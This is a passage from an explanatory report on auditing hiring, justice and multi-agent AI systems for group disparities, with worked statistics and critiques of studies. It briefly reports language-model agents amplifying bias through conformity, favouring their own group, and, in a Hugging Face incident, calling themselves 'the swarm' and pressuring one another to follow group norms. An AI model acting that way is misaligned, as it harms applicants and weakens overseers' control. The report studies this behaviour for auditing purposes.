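The Barcelona result is the reverse of an emergent disparity, since the final count looked equal while individual stages and strata had gaps. It is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't stop at the final count, but weaker evidence of discrimination, because the data don't include qualifications, skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell also says the data can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

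Some of the figures need caution. The agency doesn't systematically collect results after the shortlist, so the near-equality in hiring rests on incomplete records. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries. The significance tests treat entries as independent, although one person can account for several, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous monitoring, which would create work for such firms.

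### Why a null result at the last stage proves little

Barcelona Activa had hundreds of thousands of entries, but the last stage of a smaller system may leave too few cases to test. Subasi and Chudziak (2026) had this problem in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, their audit of a rebuilt version of MTikGuard, a published classifier that uses video frames and text from speech and on-screen writing to flag TikTok clips unsuitable for children. They ran it on 790 clips and compared three groups: Vietnamese, English, and clips whose language their software could not identify.

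At the decision stage, the classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe clips in the unidentified group (16.67%) and 4 of the 46 in English (8.70%). This gap of 7.97 percentage points was the largest between any two groups, but it was based on only 58 of the 790 clips. The p-value was 0.59, so a gap at least this large would often occur by chance even if the classifier treated the groups alike.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the classifier treated the two groups alike. If the true gap were as large as the observed one, a test on 58 clips would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. The classifier would have to flag 45–50% of safe clips in the unidentified group for the test to have an 80% chance. Given the confidence intervals for the two rates, the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 points in favour of the unidentified group to 37 points against it. An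 auditor should report that range and the number of cases behind it, because readers could mistake "no significant disparity" on its own for a pass.

Subasi and Chudziak had many more clips to test at an earlier stage, where MTikGuard keeps at most 64 word pieces (whole words or fragments of words) of each clip's text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and the median English clip kept 76.2%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests).

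They attribute the difference to how the software splits words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character. They ruled out longer texts because the difference in text volume was not significant (p = 0.18), but a null result is again weak evidence of equality. Needing 6.9% more pieces would reduce the share kept from 76.2% only to about 71%, so Vietnamese clips probably did contain more text as well.

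They also trained a simple model to guess a clip's language group from the classifier's internal representations. The simple model did far better than chance with the text representation but no better than chance with the video one. We would expect a system that reads text in two languages to represent which one it is reading, so this finding alone doesn't indicate unfair treatment.

It is unclear whether the lost text affects any decision. The classifier wrongly flagged 9.86% of safe Vietnamese clips and 8.70% of safe English ones, a gap of only 1.2 points. The 7.97-point gap concerned the unidentified group, so it doesn't confirm that the text limit harms Vietnamese speakers. Subasi and Chudziak suggest that the overall pattern may arise because the classifier works well with less text, or because a real gap in decisions is too small to detect in this sample. Retraining the classifier with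 a higher limit would help settle the question.

### How a gap changes on its way to the outcome

An upstream gap affects people only if a later decision depends on it. For example, an error by a CV parser may change nothing or delete a required qualification. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) therefore suggests that a parser with slightly lower average accuracy can be the better choice if it rarely deletes required qualifications. It also recommends that systems mark each claim about a candidate as supported, contradicted or unknown, so that a later stage doesn't treat missing information as a failure.

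Later decision-makers can correct a gap if they have enough information. *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines ten years of decisions by a US federal court on whether to detain defendants before trial. Pretrial officers recommended detention more often for Black defendants than for white defendants of similar risk, but the researchers found no corresponding gap in releases. When deciding on release, judges had a full report on each defendant and could overrule the recommendation.

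At the initial hearing, where judges knew much less, release decisions did show a gap. Prosecutors requested detention more often for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants of similar risk, and the court released Hispanic defendants less often. The gap arose partly because a law entitles prosecutors to a detention hearing for certain charges. Grossman and colleagues point out that a gap at this hearing would matter even if later decisions removed it, because defendants would already have spent extra days in jail. An auditor should therefore treat delay or temporary detention as a separate outcome.

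Gaps can also grow from one decision to the next. In one jurisdiction that MDRC's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes* examined, disparities accumulated from charging through bail and detention and ended in longer sentences for Black and Hispanic people.

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, measured how racial disparity grew from one decision to the next in Michigan's child protection service. Hotline screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and investigators then decide whether to place the child in foster care. The researchers wanted to compare Black and white children who faced the same risk at home, but nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. If almost none of a screener's calls end in placement, though, nearly all of those children stay at home, and the researchers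 can estimate each group's risk from later reports of maltreatment. Calls are assigned to screeners nearly at random, so the estimate applies to other screeners' calls too.

Among children at equal risk, screeners sent calls about Black children to investigators at a rate 5 percentage points (8%) higher than calls about white children. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care at a rate 1.7 points (50%) higher. Over both stages, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to lead to foster care.

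Finding where this gap entered did not settle how to fix it. The gap was concentrated among children who faced further maltreatment at home. In that group, 8.5% of calls about Black children led to placement, compared with 4.5% of calls about white children. Baron and colleagues suggest that white children in danger may be getting too little protection, so equalising the rates by placing fewer Black children could do harm.

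### Dividing a gap between components

Even when each stage has a gap of its own, there is more than one way to divide the total. Take the earlier example in which the first stage passes 60% of X and 50% of Y, and the second passes 50% of the remaining X applicants and 42% of the remaining Y applicants. The whole process selects 30% of X and 21% of Y, a gap of 9 points. The first stage's gap is 10 points, but those 10 points matter only for people who would pass the second stage. The auditor can weight them by Y's second-stage rate or by X's:

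| Weights | First stage's share | Second stage's share |
|---|---|---|
| Y's rate at stage 2, X's rate at stage 1 | 0.10 × 0.42 = 4.2 points | 0.08 × 0.60 = 4.8 points |
| X's rate at stage 2, Y's rate at stage 1 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0 points | 0.08 × 0.50 = 4.0 points |

Both rows add up to 9 points, but a different stage contributes more in each. Baron and colleagues used both versions and reported that screeners accounted for 13–19% of the gap in placements and investigators for the rest.

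Reporting a range doesn't help with the two hiring agents. Agent A has no gap on the full pool, so either set of weights assigns the entire 25-point gap in interviews to agent B. Yet the company could run B first and interview exactly the same people:

| Order | Impact ratio at the first agent | Impact ratio at the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 1.00 | B: 0.375 |
| B, then A | B: 1.00 | A: 0.375 |

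When a gap arises only from the combination of two agents, it first shows up after the second one acts, so whichever agent goes second appears responsible. To find what causes the gap, the auditor has to change the system and run it again.

#### Replacing a component

An auditor can test a component by replacing it with a lottery that passes the same share of people. If a lottery passes half of the applicants whom A passed, 25% of each group gets an interview and the gap disappears. The same happens if a lottery replaces A. Each replacement removes the full 25-point gap, so the two effects add up to 50 points, twice the actual gap. When separate effects add up to more than the total, the components are interacting.

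An auditor who suspects that a model's training caused the problem can apply the same idea to its training stages. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) removes one stage, restarts from the last version saved before that stage, and trains the following stage with the same data and settings.

An organisation can't replace a human decision-maker so easily, but it can vary the information that person sees. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that gave child protection workers information from an algorithm. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, though the estimates were imprecise. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) examined another child-welfare tool and found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers who used it. A gap in an algorithm's scores therefore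 doesn't show that removing the algorithm would reduce the gap in outcomes.

#### Changing an input

An auditor can also leave the components in place and change what enters them. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at a component by changing only the demographic signal that enters it, rerunning the system and measuring how the result differs. To test whether a gap passes through a particular hand-off, the auditor can run two copies of an application that differ only in that signal through A, then give B one copy together with A's output for the other. If swapping the output changes B's decision, A's output carries the difference.

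Such tests can explain why a repair at the end of a chain fails. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave teams of medical language models copies of the same case that differed only in the patient's stated race or sex. Removing every demographic word from the input to the final step did not close the racial gap, because the earlier agents' ordinary clinical numbers, such as urgency levels, already reflected it. But like any paired test, this method would miss the emergent gap between the two hiring agents.

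#### Averaging over orders

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) deals with the same problem in bank forecasting. Analysts often explain the difference between two forecasts by replacing one input at a time and recording how the forecast changes. These changes always add up to the total difference, but each input's share depends on the order of replacement. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging each input's effect over every possible order.

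The auditor starts with lotteries in place of both hiring agents, which produces no gap. Switching in A changes nothing, and then switching in B creates the 25-point gap, so B's effect is 25 points. In the opposite order, A's effect is 25 points and B's is zero. Averaged over the two orders, each agent's effect is 12.5 points.

The method is more informative with a third component. Suppose agent C passes 60% of the X applicants and 50% of the Y applicants who reach it, whatever A and B have decided, and its lottery would pass 55% of each group. Together, the three agents select 24% of X and 7.5% of Y, a gap of 16.5 points. C contributes 2.75 points when it is added after both A and B, which happens in two of the six possible orders, and 2.5 points in the other four, for an average of 2.58.

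| Component | Shapley value (points) | Fall in the gap if a lottery replaces only this component (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.96 | 14.00 |
| B | 6.96 | 14.00 |
| C | 2.58 | 2.75 |

C has the smallest Shapley value, even though it is the only agent with a gap when tested alone. The Shapley values add up to 16.5 and can be used to report how the gap divides among the agents. The last column is a better guide to repair because it shows the effect of fixing one component. A's value of 6.96 doesn't mean that fixing A would remove 6.96 points, or that A's owner is at fault for that much of the gap.

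The method needs a run for every combination of original and replaced components, which is 2^k runs for k components, or 1,024 for ten. Mei and Lin describe a version that needs fewer runs, the Owen value, which keeps related components together when it varies the order of replacement. With two groups of five, it needs at most 124 runs, but it generally gives different shares from the full method, so the auditor should fix the groups before seeing any results. Every combination must also be able to run. If B can't work without A's score, the auditor should treat A and B as one component.

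Researchers have applied Shapley values to related questions. *Who's responsible?* (2019) divides an accuracy disparity of 22.9 percentage points between a learning algorithm and its training data, and attributes 22.1 points to the algorithm. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides a group gap among a classifier's input features and notes that opposite contributions can cancel, leaving no overall gap. *ShapleyPipe* (2025) gives a data-preparation step a separate value for each position in a pipeline. That would suit agents whose apparent effect depends on their order, but the method measures usefulness, not disparity. An auditor would therefore have to adapt one of these methods to divide a group gap among the stages of a hiring system.

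All the rerun methods also require access to every component. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that the parser, the ranking algorithm, the score thresholds and the employer's settings may come from different parties, none of which can see the whole system.

### When the gap changes between audits

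In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other. But the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, and a gap in points tends to shrink when rates fall. If the data include about as many men as women, the impact ratio for women rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the lower rates alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The groups' rates therefore did converge, but by less than the change in points suggests. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether they converged because treatment became fairer or because different people were competing for the vacancies.

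Rerunning old and new versions of a system can separate such explanations. Suppose the gap falls from 6 points to 2 after both the applicants and the model have changed. The auditor runs each model on each year's applicants:

| | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 points | 5 points |
| New model | 2 points | 2 points |

If the applicants change first, they account for 1 point of the fall and the model accounts for 3. If the model changes first, it accounts for all 4. The average over the two orders is 0.5 points for the applicants and 3.5 for the model.

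An auditor can find where a gap entered past decisions only if someone has kept the old model and the old applications. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors continuously update parsers, retrain algorithms and adjust thresholds, so a yearly audit may describe a system that no longer exists. A company can record the version of every component with each decision and keep a fixed set of test applications. It can then rerun the whole chain on that set after each update, and use current applicants' results to detect changes in who applies.

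## Auditing a team of language-model agents

Unlike a chain of decisions, which passes people from one component to the next, a team has several language-model agents that read the same case, exchange messages and settle on one answer. For example, three agents might read a loan application, comment on one another's reasons, then approve or reject it. If the team's decisions show a gap between two groups, the agents' individual decisions may already have shown it, combining their answers may have produced it, or the discussion may have changed more decisions about one group than about the other. The auditor needs separate runs to tell these causes apart.

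### The five runs

| Run | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| 1. Each agent alone on every case, several times | Each agent's own gap, and how much its answers vary by chance |
| 2. A vote of the same agents without communication | How pooling the answers changes the gap |
| 3. The full team on the same cases, several times | What discussion adds to the vote |
| 4. The team with one feature changed | Whether the gap depends on roles, speaking order, communication links or team size |
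| 5. The team on paired cases | Whether a name or other group marker changes the answer |

The auditor can count the majority vote from the answers stored in the first run, without running the agents again. If the team uses a different decision rule, the vote should follow that rule instead. For example, if the team approves a loan only when all three agents agree, the vote should also require unanimity.

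Suppose each of three lending agents, tested alone, approves 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group. The numbers are invented.

| | Approved from X | Approved from Y | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Majority vote, no communication | 400 | 352 | 4.8 |
| Full team | 400 | 280 | 12.0 |

All three agents approve the same 400 people from X, so the majority approves them too. In Y, the agents' decisions are independent, so the chance that at least two of the three approve someone is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. Majority voting alone therefore creates a gap of 4.8 points, and discussion adds another 7.2. An auditor who didn't take the vote would attribute all 12 points to discussion, but 4.8 points would remain if the lender stopped the agents from talking.

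Voting can also widen a gap that the agents already have, even if they never discuss the cases. If three independent agents each approve 40% of X and 30% of Y, the majority approves 35.2% and 21.6%, so the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.61. With nine such agents, it falls to 0.37.

Because the vote and the team judge the same applicants, the auditor should compare their decisions case by case. Suppose discussion reversed 30 approvals and 30 rejections in X, and 90 approvals and 18 rejections in Y. The net change in approvals is zero in X and minus 72 in Y, which gives the 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 9.7. Treating the vote and the team as separate samples would widen the interval to 1.3 to 13.1. With several runs, the auditor should first average each applicant's results across runs.

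Each agent should get the same instructions when tested alone as it gets in the team. Madigan and colleagues told single agents not to give reasons but asked team members for them, so their comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of writing out reasons. Morla and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a control prompt that was as long as their reasoning prompt but didn't ask for reasoning. In some teams, every agent writes a first answer before reading the others' answers, and those first answers can serve as the solo run. If the agents speak in turn, only the first speaker's answer is independent.

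The auditor should also run the team at the same temperature the company uses. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero can make an audit repeatable, but Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that biased agreement was strongest at low temperatures. An audit run at zero could therefore find much more bias than the company's customers experience.

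For paired cases, the auditor runs the whole discussion on both versions of an application, and also runs it twice on identical copies. If the answer changes in 8% of the identical pairs, a change in 8% of the pairs with different names doesn't show that the system responds to the name, unless most of the changes favour one group. The "simulated panel" that Morla and colleagues tested can't replace running the whole discussion, because one model plays both an advocate and a reviewer within a single call and no agent reads another's message.

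A vote makes no sense when only one agent decides, such as when one agent summarises the file and another approves the loan. The auditor can then run the deciding agent without the summary, or with a neutral summary of the same length.

In every run, the auditor should store the final decision and each agent's answer after each round. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), a study of teams of hiring agents, reports that final outcomes can be balanced even when treatment earlier in the process is unequal. For example, a team might question one group's applications for more rounds than another's but approve both groups at the same rate.

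### Twenty teams that judged income and credit risk

Madigan and colleagues ran the largest comparison of language-model teams with their individual members on financial decisions. They used ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from five providers. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000, and eight judged the credit risk of 763 German bank customers. Most teams had three different models, but the detailed results include three larger teams that predicted income.

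The agents' discussions followed one of two formats. In "Memory", the agents read one another's answers and suggested refinements. In "Collective Refinement", each agent first drafted an answer alone, then revised it after reading the others' drafts. Discussion stopped when everyone agreed or after five rounds. If the agents still disagreed then, the last agent's answer counted. The income runs used about 2,000 model calls each, or roughly 1.4 per agent per person for a team of three, so most discussions must have ended almost immediately.

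The team whose accuracy gap between men and women rose from at most 0.115 to at least 0.133 was unusual. Across the 37 combinations of team and format in the detailed results, the team's accuracy gap was larger than any member's in 3, smaller than any member's in 11, and within the members' range in 23. The median change from a single model to its team was a 3% fall for income and an 8% fall for credit. Of the six measures, only the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) had a median rise.

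The rises could be much larger than the falls. At the 99th percentile, the accuracy gap on the income data grew by 129% of its starting value. Madigan and colleagues write that in extreme cases teams amplified bias by up to a factor of ten. That figure appears to come from the precision gap of one team in the Memory format:

| Gap between men and women | GPT-4.1 alone | Grok 4 alone | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | Team |
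|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.153 | 0.023 | 0.277 | 0.256 |
| Accuracy | 0.109 | 0.158 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| True positive rate | 0.131 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.033 |

The team's precision gap was 11 times Grok 4's but smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's. Grok 4's gap was so close to zero that almost any team would have looked many times worse. The team did as well as its best member on accuracy and better than all three members on true positive rate, the measure behind equal opportunity. An auditor should report changes in percentage points and show every member's gap, because a proportional change can be huge when the starting value is tiny.

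The samples were also small. About a third of the people in the income dataset are women, so the 488 probably included about 160 women and 325 men. GPT-4.1's accuracy gap of 0.109 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.18. Three changed answers about women, or six about men, would account for the rise from 0.115 to 0.133. Precision is calculated from even fewer people, since only about 11% of the women in the dataset earn more than $50,000. Madigan and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, report confidence intervals or test a vote.

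The study's summary of extreme cases in the credit data needs checking, because it puts the 99th-percentile rise in the precision gap at 414%, while the largest rise in the detailed results is 48%. The study is good evidence that a team's gap can be larger or smaller than its members' gaps, but weak evidence about how often discussion makes a gap much worse.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

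Okawa explains biased agreement with a spin model, which physicists developed to describe how atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours. Each agent chooses between two options, which count as +1 and −1, and m is the average choice. If everyone picks the first option, m is 1, and if the agents split evenly, it is 0. For a large team of identical agents, the average in the next round is

m(next) = tanh[(λz × m + h) / T]

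Here h is the agents' own preference for the first option, z is the number of other agents whose answers each one reads, λ is how strongly each answer pulls on the reader, and T is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose the total pull λz is 1 and the preference h is a mild 0.1. The share of agents choosing the first option then develops as follows:

| | Round 1 (alone) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
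|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 60% | 77% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| T = 2 | 52% | 54% | 54% | 55% | 55% |

The agents pull one another into near-unanimity when λz/T is above a critical value of around 1, and stay close to their separate preferences when it is below. The transition is gradual in small teams.

Okawa tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In one task, the agents decided which of two sets of duties, such as arranging security or ordering food, should go to a woman and which to a man. The task had no right answer, so any agreement reflected a bias. At low temperatures the agents reached near-complete agreement within a few rounds, even when their initial preferences were weak, but at higher temperatures they often didn't. Two more realistic tasks showed the same pattern, with agents favouring American shares when choosing investments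 and their own model's output when judging chatbots' answers.

The main measure in these experiments ignores the direction of the agreement. A team that unanimously gives the management job to the man in half the cases and to the woman in the other half would get the maximum score, even though it favors neither sex overall. An auditor should keep the sign of m and average it over many cases.

Okawa also fitted the formula to the answers from successive rounds to estimate each model's preference (h) and conformity (λ) separately. Testing agents individually would measure only h. DeepSeek conformed most. Llama showed little gender preference but followed the other agents, while the GPT models tended to move slightly away from the majority.

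Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed that a group can develop a bias even when its members have none at the start. Their agents played a game in which they had to coordinate on a shared choice. This result comes closest to emergent disparity in the strict sense, although the biases concerned arbitrary conventions and not groups of people. Such a bias can arise when agents' reactions to a mismatch depend on what they chose. Suppose agents with no history choose A and B equally often, but after meeting someone who chose differently, 60% of those who chose B switch and only 40% of those who chose A do. After a mismatch, an average of 1.2 agents in each pair then choose A and 0.8 choose B, so the group drifts towards A. An auditor can look for such uneven reactions by showing each agent scripted answers from imaginary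 colleagues.

### Stereotypes under cooperation, debate and competition

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), teams of four agents answered questions designed to elicit stereotypes. One question, for example, gives only the nationalities of two people at an office party and asks who got drunk. The correct answer is always that nobody can tell. Some agents had no group identity, while others were prompted to represent a social group. The table gives the share of conversations on one benchmark, BBQ, that ended without a stereotyped answer from any agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

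| | No group identity | Groups not in the question | Groups in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 93.1% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| Team told to cooperate | 93.1% | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| Team told to debate | 92.8% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Team told to compete | 86.5% | 71.8% | 26.7% |

Neutral agents that cooperated or debated did about as well as one agent alone. Agents that represented the groups in question and competed did far worse, with only 26.7% of their conversations free of stereotypes. But the measure is stricter for teams, because one stereotyped answer among four makes the whole conversation count as biased. If four agents each avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time and no two ever erred on the same question, only 45.6% of conversations would be free of stereotypes, even without any discussion. Cooperation and debate scored well above that figure, so the effect of discussion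 can't be determined without a vote or a count of the agents' separate answers for comparison. Competition scored well below it, so the discussion or the instruction to compete must have produced additional stereotypes.

The competitive prompt told each agent to advocate for its group's answer. Few companies would give that instruction to a panel assessing loan applications, but agents that negotiate for different clients might receive something similar. Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B with no group identity, for example, fell from 66.0% when working alone to 59.6% when cooperating. New stereotypes appeared mostly in the first round of communication, so an auditor who can store only part of a conversation should keep the answers from before and after that round.

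### When several agents share a bias

Wu and colleagues used prompts that favoured one sex to bias agents that predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. They measured bias as the fall in the favoured sex's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other's, compared with the same system without the biased prompts. If prompts favouring women moved the rates from 30% for both sexes to 20% for women and 35% for men, the bias would be 0.15.

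Their most complex system had an agent that explained patterns in the data, an agent that made a prediction and a judge. A conventional statistical model made its own prediction, and the judge decided only when the two predictions disagreed. In their mathematics data, with prompts that favoured women, the bias with all three agents affected exceeded the sum of the separate effects for only two of the five models:

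| Model | Sum of effects with one agent biased at a time | Effect with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Only Gemini 3's excess is large compared with the margins of error. The system's design helps explain this excess. When only the prediction agent is biased, its skewed predictions go to a neutral judge. When only the judge is biased, it receives only the cases in which the predictions disagree. When both are biased, more cases reach the judge, and it accepts the skewed predictions. An auditor who tests for a shared bias by changing one agent at a time could miss most of the effect. Because the researchers planted the bias, the results show how a bias passes through a team, but not how often teams have one.

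### Agents that favour their own group

Agents can also treat one another differently, as Caticha and colleagues' simulated agents did when they learned whom to trust. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) tested this with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each simulation had 20 agents, half given the invented label Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, an agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions, such as complimenting, criticizing or offering to cooperate. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores from 0 to 1, which the agents could see.

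When the prompts hid the labels, trust within groups and between groups differed by less than 0.01. When the agents could see the labels, trust was 0.014 to 0.100 higher within groups than between them, depending on the model, and the difference was still growing at the end. Showing only the labels of the two agents in each meeting produced part of the effect.

Llama agents gave compliments in about 85% of turns whether or not they could see the group labels, and the share of each type of action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But they complimented members of their own group 11.9 points more often than others, roughly 91% of the time compared with 79%. An auditor who counted compliments without breaking them down by the recipient's group would miss this gap.

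The size of the trust gap is weak evidence about real systems because Lee's rules raised both agents' trust after each compliment or act of cooperation, so small differences accumulated by design. The groups were also made up of agents, not applicants. The result would matter for people if each agent represented a person, such as a tenant or a job seeker, and its label revealed something about that person.

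Group labels can also change whose answers an agent accepts. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.7% when the seven were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. The groups were AI or human, model families, or arbitrary colours. The rate fell furthest, to 4.2%, when the seven had a different colour from the model.

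When Soffer and colleagues added one participant from the other group who gave the correct answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer even more often, in 21.4% of trials. When the models were asked to reason first, conformity without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group differences disappeared. An auditor of a team that mixes vendors should therefore test it with and without the vendors' names on the messages, using the company's reasoning settings.

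### Changing one feature at a time

Three models can fill three roles in six ways. If the gap between groups stays with a role when the models swap places, the role's instructions are the likely cause. If it follows a model, the auditor should look at that model first. The auditor should also rotate the speaking order, particularly if the last agent settles disagreements.

The auditor can test the effect of communication links by letting each agent read fewer of the others' messages. Nguyen and colleagues did this with five cooperating agents that represented groups in the question. With GPT-4o-mini, 18.2% of conversations ended with a stereotyped answer when every agent could read all the others' messages, compared with 13.1% when the agents formed a chain. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 29.3% and 16.1%.

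Adding agents changes both the vote and the discussion, so the auditor should compare each team with the same number of agents voting without discussion. The evidence on size comes mostly from groups larger than a typical team. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or rose slightly, while the agents' bias towards one option tended to shrink. Flint et al. found that above a critical size, simulations settle into the pattern a formula predicts. Below that size, chance has a larger effect, so an audit of a small team needs more runs.

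### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | What counts as bias | Comparison | Effect of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madigan and colleagues | Income and credit risk | Gap between men and women in accuracy or errors | Each member alone | Usually a small fall, occasionally a large rise |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Stereotype questions | A stereotyped answer from any agent | One agent alone | From almost none to a large rise |
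| Okawa | Choices with no right answer | Agreement on one option | The agents' initial preference | A rise at low temperatures |
| Wu and colleagues | Exam results | A shift towards the favoured sex | The same system without biased prompts | Depends on the model and on which agents are biased |

Whether discussion can correct mistakes depends on the task. In predicting income, one agent can point out evidence that another overlooked. When agents divide duties between a man and a woman, no fact favours either answer, so they have little reason to resist the majority. The correct response to the stereotype questions is to give no definite answer, so any push towards one counts as bias.

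The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion even when the task and measure stay the same. The team of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a precision gap 11 times that of Grok 4, 70% larger than the members' average and 8% smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's. For a company deciding whether to replace one model with a team, the right baseline is the model it would replace. Testing whether discussion causes harm requires comparing the team with a vote by the same agents without discussion.

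Results also depend heavily on the model. In Wu and colleagues' simplest system, where a single agent had the prompt favouring women, the shift was 0.088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.387 for Gemini 3. The newest models in these experiments are those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+. Madigan and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and open models of similar age. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so none of the figures can substitute for testing a team that a company uses today.

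All of these experiments used simulations or benchmark data. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a finding that 90% of studies of language-model societies break at least one principle of validity. For evidence from outside the laboratory, Soffer and colleagues cite the investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another to follow the group's norms. They formed a group identity without an experimenter assigning them labels, but the incident is harder to turn into a measurement because it involved no applicants whose outcomes an auditor could compare.

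## Auditing across organisations: shared vendors and competing advertisers

Unlike the owner of a team of agents, an employer that shares a market with others can't run the whole system. Vendors that sell screening tools to many employers see more of it, as do platforms that choose which of many competing advertisements to show each person. An audit across organisations usually has to start with the records of these vendors or platforms.

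### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* is the first study of one vendor's live screening decisions for many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

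Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended. They don't know whom the employers hired.

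Pooling all the positions gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.90, comfortably above 0.8. Testing each position separately gives a different picture:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with enough data to test | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) |
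| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) |

These counts include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants. The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that the researchers could test for this group. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers expect that this made their counts too low.

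The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.87% of this group's applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants.) If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

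The pooled and separate results differed mostly because pooling averaged positions with large gaps and positions with small ones. Stanford HAI explains the difference using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. This can happen, but large reversals were rare in these data, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

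Each gap belongs to a single model, and testing that model on its own applicants reveals it, so none of this is emergent disparity. An auditor should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each position. New York City's rules don't clearly require that. Their worked example appears to merge all the data a vendor has collected from several employers, so a vendor with the pymetrics figures could publish a ratio of 0.90 and comply.

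Tests before release had not prevented the gaps either. Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from every model, and outside researchers in an earlier study it funded found that the seven models they inspected had to meet this constraint during training. A model can meet the constraint on one population and violate it on the people who apply, which may have happened here.

### Rejection by every employer

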